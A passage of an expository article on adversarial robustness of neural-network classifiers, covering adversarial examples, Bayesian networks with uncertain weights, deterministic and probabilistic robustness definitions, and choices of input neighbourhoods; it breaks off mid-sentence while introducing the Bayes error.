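# Deterministic adversarial robustness and its probabilistic generalisation for neural networks

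## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and uncertain weights

Researchers study the adversarial robustness of machine-learning models mostly in neural networks that classify images. A network is robust at a given input if no small change to that input moves its output outside a range of acceptable answers. An ordinary network's weights, the internal numbers it learns, are fixed once training ends, so it is either robust at an input or not. Some networks, however, have uncertain weights or draw random numbers while they run. Robustness can then be defined in more than one way, and researchers have replaced the yes-or-no question with several questions about probabilities.

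### How a classifier produces an answer

A network that sorts images into n classes receives each image as a vector x, with one number per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer gives n scores, one per class. The weights in these sums, together with a few additive constants, form a single vector w. The notation f^w stands for the function that the network computes with weights w, and f^w_c(x) for the score of class c. This function is deterministic, so the same x and w always give the same scores.

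Scores can be any real numbers. To turn them into something that behaves like probabilities, classifiers apply the softmax function σ, which exponentiates every score and then divides by the total:

σ_c(f^w(x)) = exp(f^w_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f^w_k(x))

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 to roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest softmax value, which is also the one with the largest raw score because exponentials preserve order.

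Training usually starts with an arbitrary weight vector w and adjusts it step by step to raise the softmax values of the correct labels in the training set D. It keeps only the final vector.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn against treating softmax values as measures of confidence. In their two-class example, the fitted function keeps increasing beyond the range of the training data, so the model assigns class 1 a probability of 1 at a point far from any training example.

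### Adversarial examples and their discovery

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed very slightly and for which the network gives a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, measured after GoogLeNet, the classifier they were attacking, has converted the image to real numbers. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet classified the altered one as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

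The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues examined a common but usually unstated assumption in computer vision, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify all images very close to it. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping all pixel values within their legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate one. This worked for every network and image they tried. For example, they altered a handful of randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of that period, labelled every one of them an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

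Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change causes almost no errors, and this is the 2013 finding that matters most for later definitions of robustness. One network in the study classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every digit, while larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets in the space of images, which random sampling around a given image hardly ever hits but a deliberate search finds every time.

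They also found that the pockets of different networks overlap. When they fed the 100-unit network adversarial examples built against a simple linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.1, it misclassified 35.9% of the digits. Noise of that size had no effect on the same network. Some examples also carried over between networks whose training sets had no images in common, which a fault in one particular training run could not explain.

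Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks in high-dimensional spaces, whereas others had earlier guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. In a weighted sum over d inputs, with weights of average magnitude a, moving each input by only ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·a·d, because the small contributions all have the same sign and add up. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. If ε and a are both 0.1 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the sum rises by nearly 8, easily enough to change a classification. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

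The same reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to build adversarial examples. It computes once how the training loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the method raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9%. A stronger network, of a type called maxout, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average softmax value of 97.6% for those wrong answers. The warning against reading softmax values as confidence therefore also applies to inputs close to the data.

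The subject is still open more than a decade later. As its title indicates, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns how common the weakness is among convolutional networks, which most image classifiers use.

### Networks with uncertain weights

Many different weight vectors usually fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. Ordinary training keeps only one of these vectors, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all of them.

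The distribution starts as a prior, p(w), which states how plausible each weight vector is before anyone looks at the data. The prior is a choice, and practice varies. In the benchmark of *probly* (2026) the prior for a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. For the much larger ImageNet collection the same benchmark centres the prior on the weights of a network that someone has already trained, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The data then enter through the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training set. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

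p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Compared with the prior, the posterior gives more probability to weight vectors that explain the data well and less to the others. A draw from the posterior is a single weight vector w. Once w is drawn, f^w is a deterministic network with fixed weights, so every tool for ordinary networks applies to it.

To classify an image, a Bayesian network does not normally rely on one draw. It averages the softmax outputs over the whole posterior, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution:

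p(c | x, D) = ∫ σ_c(f^w(x)) · p(w | D) dw

The predicted class is the one with the highest average output. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe this averaging as an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. In practice, one draws a finite number of weight vectors and averages the resulting outputs; *probly* uses 100.

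The averaged prediction can differ from the predictions of most of the networks being averaged. Suppose three equally probable networks classify an image of a traffic sign, assigning softmax values of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 to "speed limit" and the remainder to "warning sign". Two of the three predict a speed limit, but the mean for that class is only 0.40, so the Bayesian network predicts a warning sign. Claims about networks drawn from the posterior are therefore distinct from claims about their averaged prediction, even for a single unaltered image.

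Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging several models gave no significant protection against adversarial examples. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between models, but Szegedy and colleagues had already observed that these errors overlap. Some still hoped that Bayesian networks would do better, because their uncertainty estimates might flag a suspicious input. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the evidence, traced several favourable results to programming errors, and concluded that Bayesian networks have no meaningful inherent robustness. Robustness therefore has to be defined and checked for each Bayesian network, as for any other network.

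### Approximating the posterior

Bayes' rule for a neural network is easy to write down but practically impossible to evaluate exactly, because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. Three approximations recur in the robustness literature.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weight vector as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its path, accepts or rejects the end point, and repeats. The accepted weight vectors follow the true posterior more closely as the run gets longer, with no assumption about the posterior's shape. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2012) explains the method at length.

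Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the approximation differs from the posterior. The version by Blundell and colleagues needs about twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, and drawing new weight vectors from the fitted distribution takes little computation.

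Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this amounts to a form of variational inference, so each pass with a new random set of units switched off counts as a draw from an approximate posterior.

The amount of computation required largely determines which method people use. Researchers treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference, but the experiments in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran it on hundreds of TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Methods that need less computation scale to much larger networks, but their approximations often differ substantially from the reference posterior, according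 to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). A reported probability of robustness therefore describes the approximate posterior used to compute it, and only indirectly the exact one. Two teams with the same architecture, prior and data can report different probabilities because one sampled and the other fitted Gaussians.

### From a yes-or-no statement to a probability

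This subject takes its name from *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, in which Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) call their measure "a probabilistic generalisation of the usual statement of (deterministic) robustness". They take a test input x* and a set T of inputs, typically those close to x*. The simpler of their two versions is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has some input in T whose softmax output lies further than a chosen distance from the output at x*. Each draw is an ordinary network, which either has such an input or does not. If the posterior shrinks to a single weight vector, the probability can only be 0 or 1, as in the deterministic case.

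"Probabilistic robustness" has two meanings in the literature. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the posterior gives an acceptable output on every input in T. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses it for the probability that one fixed network keeps its prediction when its input is randomly perturbed. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits this second usage to work by Webb and colleagues in 2018. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) lists a thresholded form of it, which requires the share of misclassified neighbours to stay below a tolerance κ, so the result is yes or no rather than a probability. The safest names for the two meanings are probabilistic robustness over weights and probabilistic robustness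 over perturbations, because one can be near 1 while the other is zero for the same network. If a fixed network misclassifies exactly one millionth of the neighbourhood of an image, a perturbation drawn uniformly from that neighbourhood is harmless with probability 0.999999, which is the network's probabilistic robustness over perturbations. But the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example, so if the posterior puts all its probability on this network, the probabilistic robustness over weights is zero.

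## The standard definition for a network with fixed weights

For a network with fixed weights w, adversarial robustness is a single logical statement about a set T of inputs and a set S of outputs. The network is robust on T if

for all x in T, f^w(x) is in S.

Wicker and colleagues call a pair of such sets a robustness specification. They note that a pair of this form can also express other properties of networks, such as treating similar individuals fairly.

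The statement has four parts. The neighbourhood T is most often the set of all inputs within some distance ε of the test input x*. The words "for all" mean that one bad input in T makes the statement false, however rare such inputs are. The output must lie in the safe set S, which contains the allowed answers. The last part is the fixed function f^w. Wicker and colleagues point out that verification methods for ordinary networks depend on it because they assume each weight has one known value.

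### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and outputs "positive" if the score is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. At the test input x* = (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is "positive". Let T be the set of all points whose coordinates each differ from the corresponding coordinate of x* by at most ε, and let S be the set of all scores above 0.

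Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the score by 2ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by another ε. The two coordinates contribute separately to the sum, so making both changes gives the lowest score in T, which is 1.5 − 3ε. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when ε is below 0.5. For example, the lowest score is 0.3 when ε = 0.4, but when ε = 0.6 the point (0.4, 1.1) lies in T and has a score of −0.3.

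At ε = 0.5 the lowest score is exactly 0, which this classifier treats as negative, so robustness fails. If the safe set also included 0, the classifier would be robust at ε = 0.5. Definitions in the literature differ on how to treat such ties. The choice rarely matters in practice, but it determines whether an inequality should be strict.

### Three equivalent forms

A "for all" statement is false exactly when it has a counterexample, so the network is robust on T if and only if T contains no adversarial example. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, likewise define an adversarial example as any point that refutes robustness. In the example with ε = 0.6, the point (0.4, 1.1) is adversarial.

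The same statement can take the form of an inequality. If c is the class that should win, its margin at x is its lead over the strongest rival:

m(x) = f^w_c(x) − max_{k ≠ c} f^w_k(x)

Class c scores highest at x exactly when m(x) is positive. It scores highest throughout T exactly when the smallest value of m over T, called the worst-case margin, is positive. This smallest value exists because T is closed and bounded and the network is continuous. In the two-input classifier, the score serves as the margin, so the worst-case margin is 1.5 − 3ε. The worst-case margin gives more information than the yes-or-no answer. The classifier is robust at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, but its worst-case margin is 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and only 0.3 at ε = 0.4.

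The definition can also be stated in terms of distance. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, define the robustness of a classifier at x* as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes another class score as high as the correct one. A ball of radius ε around x* contains no adversarial example if and only if this distance, r, is greater than ε. In the example, r is 0.5, which is the score of 1.5 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a linear classifier always has a closed formula for this distance. A deep network has no formula this simple, because its scores change at different rates in different parts of the input space.

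As ε grows, an input can change from robust to not robust only once, because larger balls contain the smaller ones. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early algorithm for proving such statements, shows this on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The experiment tested five inputs at five radii between 0.01 and 0.1. Three inputs were robust at all five radii. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05, so their r lies between those two values.

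### Which answers count as wrong

"The network must not change its answer" and "the network must not be wrong" are different output conditions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature used three notions of an adversarial example without always telling them apart. Write f(x) for the predicted class at the original input x, and x′ for the perturbed input. Then x′ is an adversarial example under

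- prediction change, if f(x′) differs from f(x), the network's own answer at x;
- corrupted instance, if f(x′) differs from the true label of x;
- error region, if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

The definitions give different results at a misclassified test point. Suppose that x* = (1, 0.5) and all points near it belong to the negative class, and let ε = 0.1. Scores in T run from 1.2 to 1.8, so the classifier predicts "positive" throughout T and is robust under prediction change. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region notions, every point in T is an adversarial example, including x* itself, so the classifier would fail even at ε = 0. Brau and colleagues, whose definition uses prediction change, note that a proof of robustness at such a point guarantees only that the model stays "confidently wrong" nearby.

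The definitions also disagree about a perfect classifier. Suppose the true class is positive exactly when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 0, and let ε = 0.6. At (0.4, 1.1) the classifier correctly switches to "negative". Prediction change and corrupted instance both count this point as an adversarial example, but the error-region notion does not, because the prediction is correct. Diochnos and colleagues use the general version of this case to argue for the error-region notion, since the other notions can assign a high risk to a classifier that makes no errors.

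They also calculated how much the notions can differ in a simple learning problem. Inputs are strings of random bits. The true rule and the learned rule each have a list of bits and answer yes if every bit on their list is 1. Robustness is the average number of bits that an adversary must flip. This average is about half the length of the learned list if the adversary's goal is to change the learned rule's answer, and at most one more than the length of the shorter list if the goal is to reach a misclassified input.

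Suppose the learned list has 20 bits and the true list consists of 2 of them. A random input has about 10 of the 20 bits set to 0, so changing the learned rule's output from no to yes takes about 10 flips. But an adversary who only wants a wrong output can set the 2 bits of the true list to 1, which takes one flip on average. The correct output is then yes, but the learned rule still outputs no. Prediction change would overstate the robustness of this rule about tenfold.

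If the network classifies x correctly, prediction change and corrupted instance coincide, because f(x) equals the true label of x. If the true label is constant across T, corrupted instance and error region coincide. When both conditions hold, all three notions agree. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give image classification as a natural setting where this happens, because an imperceptible change to a picture does not alter what it shows.

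Even there, the agreement holds only for images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Blaas and Roberts measured the difference on handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. They studied the averaged predictions of Bayesian networks, but the distinction is the same for any classifier. One of their networks had collapsed to an almost constant answer and was right on 10% of unaltered digits. Under attack, it still matched the true labels on 10% of digits and its own earlier answers on 100%. Their most accurate network classified 94.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Under attack, it matched the true labels on 30.9% and its own earlier answers on 35.7%. Robustness figures based on prediction change should therefore be reported with ordinary accuracy, because a useless network can score 100%.

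Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that the error-region notion is usually impossible to measure because the perturbed inputs have no labels. They use the corrupted-instance notion for scores over a whole data set, and observe that measures for single inputs are usually based on whether the prediction changes.

### Conditions on the scores themselves

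A network that predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, has no classes to preserve. The usual condition is then that the output may move by at most δ:

for all x in T, ‖f^w(x) − f^w(x*)‖ ≤ δ

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend a version of this for classifiers as well, with a limit on the change in each class's score. They argue that near the border between two classes, a change of label may be acceptable but a sudden jump in the scores is not. They tested the condition on a collision-avoidance network at five inputs, with an input radius of 0.018. It held at three of the inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02 and at all five with 0.03.

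Bounded deviation does not imply that the predicted class stays the same, or vice versa. If the softmax values of two classes move from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.49 and 0.51, each changes by only 0.03, but the predicted class changes. Conversely, the top class's value can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 and the prediction will stay the same. Bounded deviation does guarantee the same class when δ is less than half the margin at x*, because the top class's value then falls by less than half the margin and any other class's value rises by less than half.

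Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, tested how much the choice of condition affects results. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then used Marabou, a program for proving properties of networks, to find the share of test images that met each condition. They tested bounded deviation, a correct class throughout T, and a Lipschitz condition, under which the output may change by at most L times the distance between x and x*. The Lipschitz condition implies bounded deviation with δ = Lε, and is stricter because it also forbids steep changes arbitrarily close to x*.

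The results for the networks that they had trained towards the Lipschitz condition were:

| Condition on the whole neighbourhood | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Output moves by at most δ | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Correct class scores highest | 34.0% | 4.5% |
| Lipschitz condition | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same network is robust on every clothing image, on a third of them or on none, depending on S. Part of the gap between the top two rows may come from images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, because the answer is compared with the true label only in the second row.

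Many output conditions fit one format. Wicker and colleagues take S to be a convex polytope, the set of all score vectors y that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

S = {y : C y + d ≥ 0}

Each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of the vector d, defines one inequality. If there are three classes and class 1 is correct, the requirements are y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0, so the rows of C are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and d is zero. These inequalities allow ties. Small negative entries in d rule them out, because y₁ must then exceed each of the other outputs by a minimum margin. For a network with a single output y, requiring y to stay within δ of a reference value y₀ takes two rows, y − y₀ + δ ≥ 0 and y₀ + δ − y ≥ 0.

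Sometimes only one particular mistake matters, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. For such cases, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes a targeted form of robustness, which requires that no input in the region receive a given label j. With three or more classes, the set of scores for which j is not the highest is not convex, so it cannot be a single polytope. A simple substitute is the single inequality requiring the correct class to score higher than j. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because it also rules out cases in which j scores higher than the correct class but a third class scores higher than both.

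### From one input to a test set

Everything so far concerns one neighbourhood. To score a network as a whole, researchers average over labelled inputs (x, y), where y is the true label. Wang and colleagues write adversarial risk as the expected value of the worst loss in each neighbourhood. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, this becomes

adversarial risk = E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ in T(x)} 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

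where T(x) is the neighbourhood of x. The maximum is 1 if T(x) contains even one misclassified point, by the corrupted-instance notion, and 0 if it contains none. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Brau and colleagues define it equivalently as the probability that the network is both correct and robust at a randomly drawn input, and at ε = 0 it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The two-input classifier shows how the counting works. With ε = 0.1, a perturbation can move any score by at most 0.3.

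| Test input | True class | Score | Score after the worst shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | positive | 1.5 | 1.2 | correct and robust |
| (0.3, 0.4) | positive | 0.2 | −0.1 | correct, not robust |
| (0.2, 0.9) | negative | −0.5 | −0.2 | correct and robust |
| (0.6, 0.2) | negative | 1.0 | 0.7 | wrong throughout |

Ordinary accuracy is 3 out of 4 and robust accuracy is 2 out of 4. Counting the points whose prediction does not change would give 3 out of 4, because it would include the last row. Averaging the distances r instead avoids having to choose ε. Blaas and Roberts mention the mean and the minimum over the test points as usual summaries.

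The underlying definition is deterministic, even though robust accuracy is a fraction and, over a data distribution, a probability. Only the choice of test input is random. For a given input, the network either satisfies the definition in that input's neighbourhood or does not, so a robust accuracy of 0.6 means that the definition holds for 60% of test inputs. Probabilistic robustness over weights instead gives a probability for a single neighbourhood.

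Taking the average over each neighbourhood instead of the maximum would give a different quantity. Casadio and colleagues calculated both kinds of score and found that bounded deviation held 100% of the time at randomly sampled points in the neighbourhoods, a figure they considered deceptively high. Their clothing network with ordinary training met the same condition over the entire neighbourhood for only 0.5% of images.

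### Local and global robustness

Robustness at a chosen input is local. A network can be robust at every image in a test set and still not be robust at an image outside it, since a proof for one neighbourhood does not extend to another. Global robustness is meant to cover all inputs at once. The obvious definition requires that any two inputs within distance ε of each other receive the same class.

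Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier on real-valued inputs that uses at least two classes meets this definition for any positive ε. On the straight line between two inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes, the prediction must switch somewhere, and two points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. In the two-input classifier, (0.5, 1) has a score of 0 and lies on the border between the classes, so an arbitrarily small step can change its class. A perfect classifier fails as well, since the true classes also have a border.

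They illustrate the practical side with a single-input classifier that was trained on five points and has its decision border at about 0.6946. If only the training points are checked, the classifier appears robust for any radius below 0.0054, the distance from the border to the training point at 0.7, but at the border itself it is not robust for any radius. They conclude from this that attempts to certify robustness are futile, which goes further than their proof allows, because a proof of local robustness at 0.7 remains correct even though robustness fails at 0.6946. Their objection does hold against presenting local results at a few sampled points as a property of the whole network.

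One way to write a global definition that networks can satisfy is to constrain scores instead of classes. *Reluplex* requires that, for any two inputs within a given distance, each score differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. A network can then have borders between classes and still satisfy the definition, as long as its scores change gradually across them. Global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness because neither input is fixed, so the algorithm has to analyse two copies of the network at once, over a much larger set of inputs. Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that their implementation could handle networks with several hundred nodes for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness.

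Alternatively, the network can decline to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output, "abstain", and require only that two inputs within distance ε of each other never receive different real classes. Their network answers only where it can guarantee that its original prediction is constant within ε/2. If it gives two inputs different real classes, their balls of radius ε/2 cannot share a point, so the inputs must be more than ε apart. A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so satisfying it means little without a measure of accuracy. On handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues reached 63% accuracy with guaranteed robustness at a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

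These definitions are not interchangeable, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreement on which of the several versions in use should be called robustness. The property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers every possible input, including noise that no camera would record. A local specification avoids that problem because it is centred on a chosen input x*. Wicker and colleagues use this local form for networks with uncertain weights.

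## The neighbourhood condition on inputs

Choosing T means assuming that every input in it should produce an output in the same safe set S. The definition of robustness includes this assumption without testing it, so a proof on T shows that the outputs stay in S, not that they should. Diochnos and colleagues use "truth proximity" for the assumption that the true label stays constant near an input, and warn that it does not hold in general.

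### Norm balls

The usual ball around x* contains every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change r = x − x*. Three norms are common:

- ℓ∞: ‖r‖∞ = max_i |r_i|, the largest change to any single value
- ℓ2: ‖r‖₂ = √(Σ_i r_i²), the ordinary Euclidean length
- ℓ1: ‖r‖₁ = Σ_i |r_i|, the total of all changes

In an image, an ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change at once, but none by more than ε. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, whether an attacker changes a few pixels or all of them. An ℓ2 ball limits the sum of the squared changes to ε², so a large change to one pixel uses more of the limit than many small changes with the same total. Some papers instead limit how many pixels can change, but not by how much, and call this ℓ0, although it is not strictly a norm.

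The choice of norm affects the limit on ε even for the two-input classifier of the previous section, whose score 2x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 at x*. The neighbourhood there was an ℓ∞ ball, and the limit was 0.5. Under ℓ1, the attacker lowers the score most by changing only x₁, which has the larger weight. The score then falls by 2ε, and the limit is 0.75. Under ℓ2, the score falls by at most √5·ε, because √5 is the Euclidean length of the weight vector (2, −1), and the limit is about 0.67.

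These limits move much further apart as the number of inputs grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. If all of them change by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The same calculation for two other changes gives:

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96 |
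| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.54 | 307 |

The first two changes have almost the same ℓ2 size, but the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains only the first. Radii for different norms therefore cannot be compared directly. The largest ℓ2 ball inside this ℓ∞ ball has radius 0.03, and the smallest ℓ2 ball containing it has radius 1.74, about 55 times as large.

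Feng and colleagues give the usual ℓ∞ radii as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They say these became the most common choices in particular because standard networks misclassify everything at such radii. This makes the radii convenient for comparing defences, since an undefended network scores close to zero. But the networks' errors do not show whether a person would still give every image in the ball the same label.

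### Neighbourhoods that are not balls

The definition works for any set of inputs. Cardelli and colleagues require only that T be bounded, and they allow the reference input x* to lie outside it. When x* is outside T, the condition compares the output at x* with the outputs on a separate set of inputs. For example, x* might be a clear photograph of a road sign and T a set of foggy ones.

T can also be finite. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of a set of inputs produced by an attack. Checking robustness then takes only one run of the network per input, but the result covers only those inputs. In their experiments, they ran the attack separately on each network drawn from the posterior, so the set differed between networks.

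In another of their tests, on images of ones and sevens, T contained only changes to a small outlined patch, because their verification method could not handle the whole image. The same kind of set also has a practical use. If the pixels in the patch can take any legal value, T describes a sticker of unknown pattern in a known place.

Many harmless changes to an image fall outside the usual norm balls. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, as in the last row of the table, moves it more than three times the usual ℓ∞ radius, although the picture still shows the same thing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting an image by one pixel. People barely notice this, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms, because pixels along edges switch between light and dark.

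For such changes it is more natural to describe T by the transformation. The set of all rotations of x* by up to 10 degrees is

T = {R_θ(x*) : −10° ≤ θ ≤ 10°}

where R_θ rotates an image by θ. This set is a curve in the space of images, with one free parameter in place of 3,072. Testing a fine grid of angles is easy, although a grid leaves gaps between the angles that only a proof can close. Brightness, contrast or the position of an object can serve as the parameter in the same way, as long as someone can write down a function that makes the change.

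Text cannot be changed by small numerical amounts, so T consists of edited versions of a sentence or document. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) describes a spam filter that lets an email through once someone deletes a single unimportant word. The paper measures such changes by edit distance, the number of edits that turn one text into another. Another common choice allows each word to be replaced by any synonym on a fixed list. This set is finite but grows quickly. A sentence with 12 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5¹², or about 244 million, versions. The synonym list limits the changes in place of a radius, because even a single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

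### When the true label changes inside the neighbourhood

A large enough ball around a picture of a 3 contains pictures that people read as a 5. A network that is robust on the whole ball must classify them all as a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. Their true label differs from that of the original picture, but the network's prediction stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the prediction changes.

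To find them in MNIST, they took a test digit and searched for the most similar digit of another class, after slight rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit towards that image as far as the radius allowed. One member of the team also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

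| ℓ∞ radius | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The conventional radius for MNIST is 0.3. At least a fifth of the digits in the automated test had a neighbour within that radius that most people read as a different digit. The true share may be higher, because failing to find such an image does not show that none exists within the radius.

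Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly everywhere within a radius of 0.4. On their 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but T is flawed because it contains images that should have received different labels.

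A network can be both correct and robust at two images with different labels only if the images are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their balls share the midpoint between the images, and the network can give that midpoint only one label. With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network can be correct and robust at two images of different classes. MNIST digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels. Any two of them usually differ by nearly 1 at some pixel, so their balls of radius 0.4 do not overlap. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the data set contains only centred and cleaned-up digits, and that even an unlimited number of such digits might not include the altered ones.

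The same problem arises at larger radii on colour images. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and note that some defences aimed for robustness at 32/255, four times the usual radius. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, but a network that is robust to all changes of that size has to give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label.

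Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs of this limit in CIFAR-10. They projected that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% as networks and data sets grow. From a small study with images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels.

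Choosing a smaller ε removes these images, but it also removes harmless changes that are large. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the original classification task. Under a perfect measure, any image with the same label as x* would be closer to x* than any image with a different label. With such a measure, one could classify every image without error by comparing it with one labelled example per class and giving it the label of the closest one.

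### Inputs near a class border

Even a small ball contains inputs from two true classes if its centre is close enough to the border between them. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the true class changes from negative to positive at 0.5, and that the ball's radius ε is 0.05. A classifier that switches at 0.5 makes no errors, but every input between 0.45 and 0.55 is within ε of an input that it labels differently. Its robust accuracy is therefore 90%, and no other classifier does better.

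Accuracy and robustness come into conflict if the inputs are spread unevenly. Suppose 10% of them lie between 0.45 and 0.5, 2% between 0.5 and 0.55, and another 2% between 0.55 and 0.6. The perfect classifier then has a robust accuracy of 88%. If its switch moves to 0.55, it misclassifies the 2% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, but only the 4% between 0.5 and 0.6 fail the robustness condition, so robust accuracy rises to 96%. Training for robustness therefore favours the less accurate classifier.

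In practice labels can also be uncertain before anyone perturbs the input. If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

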